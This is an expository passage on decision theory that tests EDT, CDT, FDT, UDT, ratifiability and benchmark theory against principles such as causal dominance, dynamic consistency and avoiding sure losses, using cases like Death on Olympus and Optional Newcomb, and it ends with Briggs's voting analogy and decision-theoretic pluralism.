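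Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author suggested another compromise in 2023, called open-minded updatelessness. When their agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior and chooses its policy again, so it isn't permanently bound by a plan it made in ignorance. It still ignores observations that it had already allowed for. A rival might exploit this agent by choosing when to tell it about new possibilities.

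In the same year, Demski and a colleague were working on agents that are updateless about mathematics as well as about what they observe. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and pays if the digit is even. Before an agent has calculated the digit, it thinks even and odd are equally likely and would want to be an agent that pays when asked. Once it knows the digit is odd, the even case is logically impossible. Demski and his colleague used logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them by calculating for longer. An agent could choose its policy using the probabilities from an early stage. If the stage is too early, these are little better than guesses, but by a later stage the agent may already have worked out what a rival will do and lost the chance to commit first.

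## Which principles a successor must keep

EDT, CDT and UDT each give some advice that looks absurd. A follower of EDT pays the sender of the termite letter, a follower of CDT turns down a coin that might save her life, and a follower of UDT takes the box with the bomb. Each objection relies on a principle about how a rational agent behaves. Some of these principles contradict one another, so no theory can satisfy them all.

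### Ordinary choices

The least controversial principle is that an agent should choose the act with the highest ordinary expected utility if, given everything she knows, her acts correlate only with things they cause. This covers choices like whether to carry an umbrella.

Soares and Levinstein point out that EDT, CDT and FDT all agree in such cases. UDT agrees too if nobody responds to the agent's policy itself, so the woman who has read the forecast takes her umbrella under all four theories. The principle is weak, but it excludes some theories, such as one that always recommends the alphabetically first act.

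### Paying for news

Lewis's complaint about managing the news suggests a second principle, that an agent shouldn't give up anything she values merely to get better evidence when doing so makes no difference to what happens. Isaacs and Levinstein use Torture to show that EDT violates this principle, since John pays a dollar that does nothing to protect him.

What counts as making a difference is less clear. If only causal influence counts, a one-boxer also pays for news, because she gives up $1,000 to get a good sign about a box whose contents she can't affect. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this complaint applies to FDT, which never weights a background factor by its probability given the act and doesn't count the forecast as background. A causal decision theorist can still raise the separate objection that FDT relies on the wrong counterfactuals. Followers of CDT and FDT can therefore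 both accept the principle while disagreeing about whether one-boxing violates it.

### Causal dominance and Death on Olympus

Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should never choose an act if another act causally dominates it. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, so any successor that recommends one-boxing must give up this principle.

The published version of Soares and Levinstein's paper, from 2020, includes a case designed to show that the principle is wrong. In Death on Olympus, Death again predicts where a traveller will be and goes there. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. Her payoffs, after the cost of the climb, are:

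| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities causally dominate Olympus, since each does better than Olympus in every column. But Death never makes a mistake, so she will get nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain. EDT and FDT recommend climbing, but every standard version of CDT forbids it, whatever it recommends about the two cities.

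Death doesn't have to be perfect for EDT to recommend climbing. Suppose he is right with probability r, and when he is wrong he is equally likely to be in either of the other places. Then

$$V(\text{Olympus}) = 500r - (1-r) \qquad V(\text{either city}) = 1{,}000\,(1-r)$$

and climbing is better if r is above about 66.7%.

A causal decision theorist can give the two-boxer's usual reply. The traveller who climbs the mountain gets $500, but Death was waiting there, so she would have lived and got $1,000 if she had gone to either city. That reply is as good here as it is in Newcomb's problem, but this case is more awkward. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who has made up her mind still thinks that taking both boxes is best. Here, causal dominance rules out the mountain, the only act that would bring the traveller anything, and leaves the two cities. As soon as she settles on one, she expects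 to die there and wishes she had chosen the other.

Soares and Levinstein claim that this makes climbing "optimal", but that depends on the standard for optimality. Sjölander cites them among those who say, without giving a formal reason, that one theory gets a case right and another gets it wrong. He makes the same complaint about Joyce, who says he is convinced that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem.

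Each theory satisfies a dominance principle of its own. A follower of EDT can reject an act that does worse than another in every state, provided the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act she supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT has a dominance principle analogous to CDT's, but for states that don't depend on the output of the agent's decision function, which excludes Death's location. Defenders of the theories agree on rejecting dominated acts, but disagree about which facts to hold fixed when comparing acts.

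### Free information and Optional Newcomb

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Let E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> and so on be the things she might observe, exactly one of which she will. Then

$$\sum_i \Pr(E_i)\,\max_a EU(a\mid E_i)\ \geq\ \max_a \sum_i \Pr(E_i)\,EU(a\mid E_i)$$

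The left side is the value of looking and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she could still do whatever she would have done without looking. It is larger if something she might see would make a different act better.

The woman with the umbrella has an expected utility of −2 if she decides knowing only that the chance of rain is 30%. With a free and perfect forecast, she would carry the umbrella only on wet days, and her expected utility would rise to 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6.

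Good's proof gives E<sub>i</sub> the same probability on both sides, so it assumes that deciding to look is not evidence about what she will see. This assumption fails for a follower of EDT in the problem Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb. In this problem, she can pay $1 not to see inside the opaque box, and the predictor has forecast both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take.

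Under EDT she will take both boxes if she looks and only one if she doesn't. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her options at the start are worth

$$V(\text{look}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

$$V(\text{pay not to look}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1 = 989{,}999$$

A follower of EDT pays the dollar, and would pay up to $979,000. A follower of CDT keeps her dollar because she will take both boxes whether or not she looks.

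Unlike John in Torture, she is paying to protect a later choice. She would have no reason to pay if she could bind herself for free to take one box whatever she saw, whereas being able to bind his future choices for free wouldn't change John's mind. Someone who distrusts her future self may have a good reason to stay ignorant, just as a person on a diet may prefer not to know where the biscuits are. Still, it is odd that EDT makes an agent distrust a later self who also follows EDT, wants the same things and knows more. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a follower of EDT can expect to be worse off for learning more.

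The trouble comes from combining two habits: the woman takes one box when she can't see inside, and she takes the larger amount when she knows what each act will bring. If she judges looking by the standard that led her to one-box, she has to pay to avoid looking. She can prevent this by giving up the first habit, as followers of CDT do, or the second, as followers of FDT and UDT do. A policy of taking only the opaque box whatever she sees is worth $990,000, and looking doesn't reduce that. But about one time in a hundred she will see that the box is empty, take it anyway, and leave $1,000 behind.

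### Binding oneself and acting on what one sees

An agent is dynamically consistent if she still wants to carry out the plan she originally thought best, provided her basic preferences haven't changed and she has learned only things the plan allowed for. Such an agent never wishes she could bind her later self. Yudkowsky and Soares defend dynamic consistency as a requirement, and it is a large part of the appeal of updateless decision theory (UDT).

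The opposing principle is that an agent should act on what she has observed. Its strong form requires her always to use credences that reflect everything she has observed. MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker, since it applies only when she is certain what the outcome of each act will be.

Even the weaker principle conflicts with dynamic consistency in transparent Newcomb. Before the predictor examines the woman, EDT, CDT and UDT all rank a plan to leave the $1,000 beside a full box above a plan to take both boxes. With the 99% accurate predictor from earlier, the first plan is worth $979,010 more in expectation. If she is dynamically consistent, she follows it and leaves the $1,000. But when she sees that both boxes are full, she is certain that taking both brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to take both. A theory could satisfy both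 principles here only if it did not rank the first plan higher before the prediction, which would mean giving up an expected $979,010.

Schwarz would give up dynamic consistency. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes only one leaves with a million. He accepts that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he thinks this turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Someone who didn't commit may wish she had, but in his view that doesn't settle what she should choose now.

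Yudkowsky and Soares answer from a parent's point of view. They argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange if a different theory were correct and parents had to hide textbooks on it from their children. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had already argued that followers of EDT and CDT would choose to imitate a follower of his own theory on a large class of problems if they could.

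These arguments show that a disposition to stick to good plans is worth having, at least if predictors are common. A causal decision theorist can agree, as MacAskill does, and still deny that such a disposition always produces rational acts. Rejecting this position requires assuming that the rational act is whatever the best disposition would produce, which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

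### Sure losses and missing verdicts

A theory should never recommend a series of choices that leaves an agent worse off in every possible outcome than if she had refused every offer. Nobody counts a certain loss of money in a theory's favor. Conitzer's bets show that EDT violates this principle.

CDT has a similar problem with the seller who puts $3 in each box he expects the agent not to buy. She loses 25 cents on average when she buys from him. Suppose she knows she will buy, and can pay 20 cents the day before to avoid meeting him. CDT recommends paying, so she loses 20 cents for certain, although she could have met him and bought nothing. A defender of CDT can say that this is only another case of dynamic inconsistency, in which she pays because she can't rely on her later self to refuse.

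An agent who follows UDT is safe from a guaranteed loss, as long as her policy covers all the offers and she can refuse them for free. A policy that loses money in every possible history has lower expected utility than refusing everything, so she never picks it. FDT gives the same protection when it ranks whole policies.

We also want a theory that permits at least one of the available acts in every problem. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether their theory does this in Death in Damascus. Once the traveller has adjusted her beliefs until staying and fleeing look equally good, Joyce holds that she may go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at that point, not which city she should choose. Soares and Levinstein object that a decision theory ought to guide action.

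FDT's proponents admit that it is incomplete. It needs both an account of logical counterfactuals and a measure of how similar two algorithms are, because a predictor may only approximate the agent's reasoning. Until someone supplies both, FDT gives no definite verdict in cases like MacAskill's gradual series. EDT does rather well by this standard. At least one act always has a positive probability, so EDT always has something to recommend, even if it ignores an act that the agent is certain she won't perform.

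### The theories compared

"Yes" in this table means that the theory satisfies the principle:

| | EDT | EDT with ratifiability | CDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees in ordinary choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never pays merely for news | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Respects causal dominance | No | Disputed | Yes | No | No |
| Never pays to avoid free information | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
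| Dynamically consistent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids sure losses | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Acts on what the agent has observed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Always gives a verdict | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Four of the ten disputed entries are for EDT with ratifiability. Khan mentions ratifiability, along with tickles, as an attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT, one that critics consider a failure. The results of EDT with ratifiability depend on whether the evidence comes from the agent's decision or from the act itself, including any last-minute change of mind. If it comes from the decision, no causally dominated act is ratifiable, because the dominating act looks better whatever the agent has decided. John then keeps his dollar, and the woman in Optional Newcomb takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she has no reason to pay. Beauty also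 refuses Conitzer's later bets, though I know of no proof that she is safe from every other series of bets.

But in Death on Olympus no act is ratifiable on that reading. If the traveller then falls back on plain EDT, she climbs the mountain, which is a dominated act. If she doesn't fall back on EDT, she has no advice. If the evidence instead comes from the act itself, ratifiability permits one-boxing and requires paying the sender of the termite letter, so it offers little improvement on EDT.

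CDT's entry for free information is disputed because of the mechanical blackmailer. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, a follower of CDT would pay up to $1,000 to have her own letterbox sealed, since someone who can't read a demand isn't worth blackmailing. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which excludes cases where other people respond to whether the agent looks. Still, a follower of UDT doesn't need to seal her letterbox, because she would read the demand and ignore it.

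UDT's entry for news depends on how the agent works out what follows from having a different policy. If she uses FDT's method, she never gives anything up merely for news, but if she uses conditional probabilities, she gives up smoking in Neal's story, where the lesion affects people's decision rules. The columns for FDT and UDT are otherwise the same, which is unsurprising because the 2017 version of Soares and Levinstein's paper describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT.

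### Benchmark theory

No column in the table is all "yes", so it is natural to look for a compromise. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed one, benchmark theory, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013). It weights states by their probability given the act, as EDT does. But it measures each outcome against a benchmark B(K), the average utility of all the available acts in the same state:

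$$W(A)=\sum_K \Pr(K\mid A)\,\big[u(KA)-B(K)\big]$$

Benchmark theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark in either state and taking one is $500 below it. It also recommends that Paul not press the button in Egan's example. When acts are independent of the states, it agrees with ordinary expected utility, because subtracting the benchmark then changes every act's expected utility by the same amount.

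Schwarz's *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes several problems with the theory. Suppose pressing the button is worth −90 to Paul if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, not pressing is worth 0, and he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't. Pressing scores −42.5 and not pressing scores −2.5. Now add a third option that is worse than the other two in both states, worth −210 if he is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't. This lowers the benchmarks, so pressing scores 10 and not pressing scores 5. The theory's recommendation therefore changes from not pressing to pressing because of an option Paul has no intention of choosing.

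In another of Schwarz's cases, a woman can press a red button, a green button or neither, and she is confident that her twin will do the same. If she presses neither, she gets $60 whatever her twin does. If she presses green, she gets $55 if her twin presses red, nothing if her twin presses green, and $40 if her twin presses neither. Benchmark theory recommends green, which will almost certainly get her nothing.

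Wedgwood suggested removing "insane" options, including dominated ones, before calculating the benchmark. That would deal with both cases, but Schwarz asks why we may exclude an option that the theory itself ranks highest. He also reports Rachael Briggs's reply that the terrible option need not be dominated. It could be the best in some extremely unlikely state, and adding it still shouldn't affect whether Paul presses the button.

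### Briggs's voters

Briggs thinks it is no accident that EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all face counterexamples. *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’* (2010) treats a decision rule as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves. These selves want the same things, but they can have different beliefs because choosing an act may tell the agent something about the world. Voting theorists have shown that no voting rule can satisfy every condition we want it to, and Briggs argues that the same is true of decision rules.

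In Death on Olympus, for example, the traveller has three possible future selves, one for each place she might choose, and each thinks Death is where she is. The selves in Aleppo and Damascus would each rather be in the other city, and the self on Olympus would rather be in either. All three rank Olympus last, yet the self on Olympus gets $500 and the others get nothing. A rule that follows unanimous preferences therefore rejects Olympus, while a rule that picks the self who does best chooses it.

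Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose a perfect predictor leaves nothing behind the door he expects a woman to open, $10 behind the next door clockwise, and $5 behind the third. The self who opens door 1 ranks the doors 2, 3, 1 from best to worst. The self who opens door 2 ranks them 3, 1, 2, and the self who opens door 3 ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three selves then prefer door 1 to door 2, two prefer door 2 to door 3, and two prefer door 3 to door 1, so a majority vote gives no winner.

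Briggs sets out two conditions that she thinks any adequate theory must meet, and proves that no theory can meet both. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that the problem might go away if a theory could use how strongly each self prefers one act to another, as it does for the economist Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem. Another replied that Briggs's proof uses only the order in which the selves rank the acts, but applies equally to theories that also use the strength of their preferences.

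Another complaint was that the approach can't distinguish CDT from "evil CDT", which always recommends the worst act, since both fail. That is true but a weak objection, because Briggs offers necessary conditions for a good theory and doesn't try to rank the theories that fail them. A more damaging objection would be that future selves have no claim to vote. A follower of FDT could say that the selves in Aleppo and Damascus are wrong to regret their choices, since Death would have followed them to the other city. She would then reject any condition that required her to respect their unanimous vote against Olympus. A commenter who searched the paper found no mention of timeless or updateless decision theory. It isn't obvious how the argument would apply to UDT, because selves who have updated their beliefs have no say under that theory.

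Briggs thinks her pessimistic conclusion does not affect most decisions, because the tickle defence shows that choosing an act usually tells the agent nothing new about the world. The agent's future selves then have the same beliefs and vote the same way, and all plausible decision rules agree.

### Common ground and pluralism

All sides accept the principle about ordinary choices, and all count it as a defect if a theory leads to a sure loss or gives no verdict. They can also agree not to pay merely for news and not to choose dominated acts, provided that each side decides which facts to hold fixed. They dispute whether a forecast is one of those facts, and whether an agent should follow a good plan after she has seen something that makes another act better. CDT holds the forecast fixed and has the agent act on what she has seen, while FDT lets the forecast vary and has her follow the plan.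 EDT lets the forecast vary but has her act on what she has seen.

Pluralists about decision theory doubt that these questions have a single right answer. Adam Bales explores this view in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018). Isaacs and Levinstein, who cite the paper, note that EDT maximises one kind of expected utility and CDT another, so each is optimal by its own standard and fails by the other's. For a pluralist, it may be true that one-boxing is the best news, that two-boxing does the most good given what is already in the boxes, and that a policy of one-boxing is the best one to have adopted beforehand. On this view, there is no further fact about which of these is the real meaning of "best".

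This would explain why Lewis's standoff has lasted so long, and it suits people with different jobs. Someone designing a machine that others will predict has reason to care about policies, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment causes. But the woman in front of the boxes has to take either one or two, and being told that each is best in some sense doesn't help her choose.

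A pluralist also doesn't have to accept every standard. Isaacs and Levinstein say the strongest argument against a sensible theory is one that makes its sense of "optimal" look foolish, and they offer Torture as such an argument against EDT. A pluralist who finds it convincing could drop EDT and keep CDT and UDT, but they still recommend taking different numbers of boxes.
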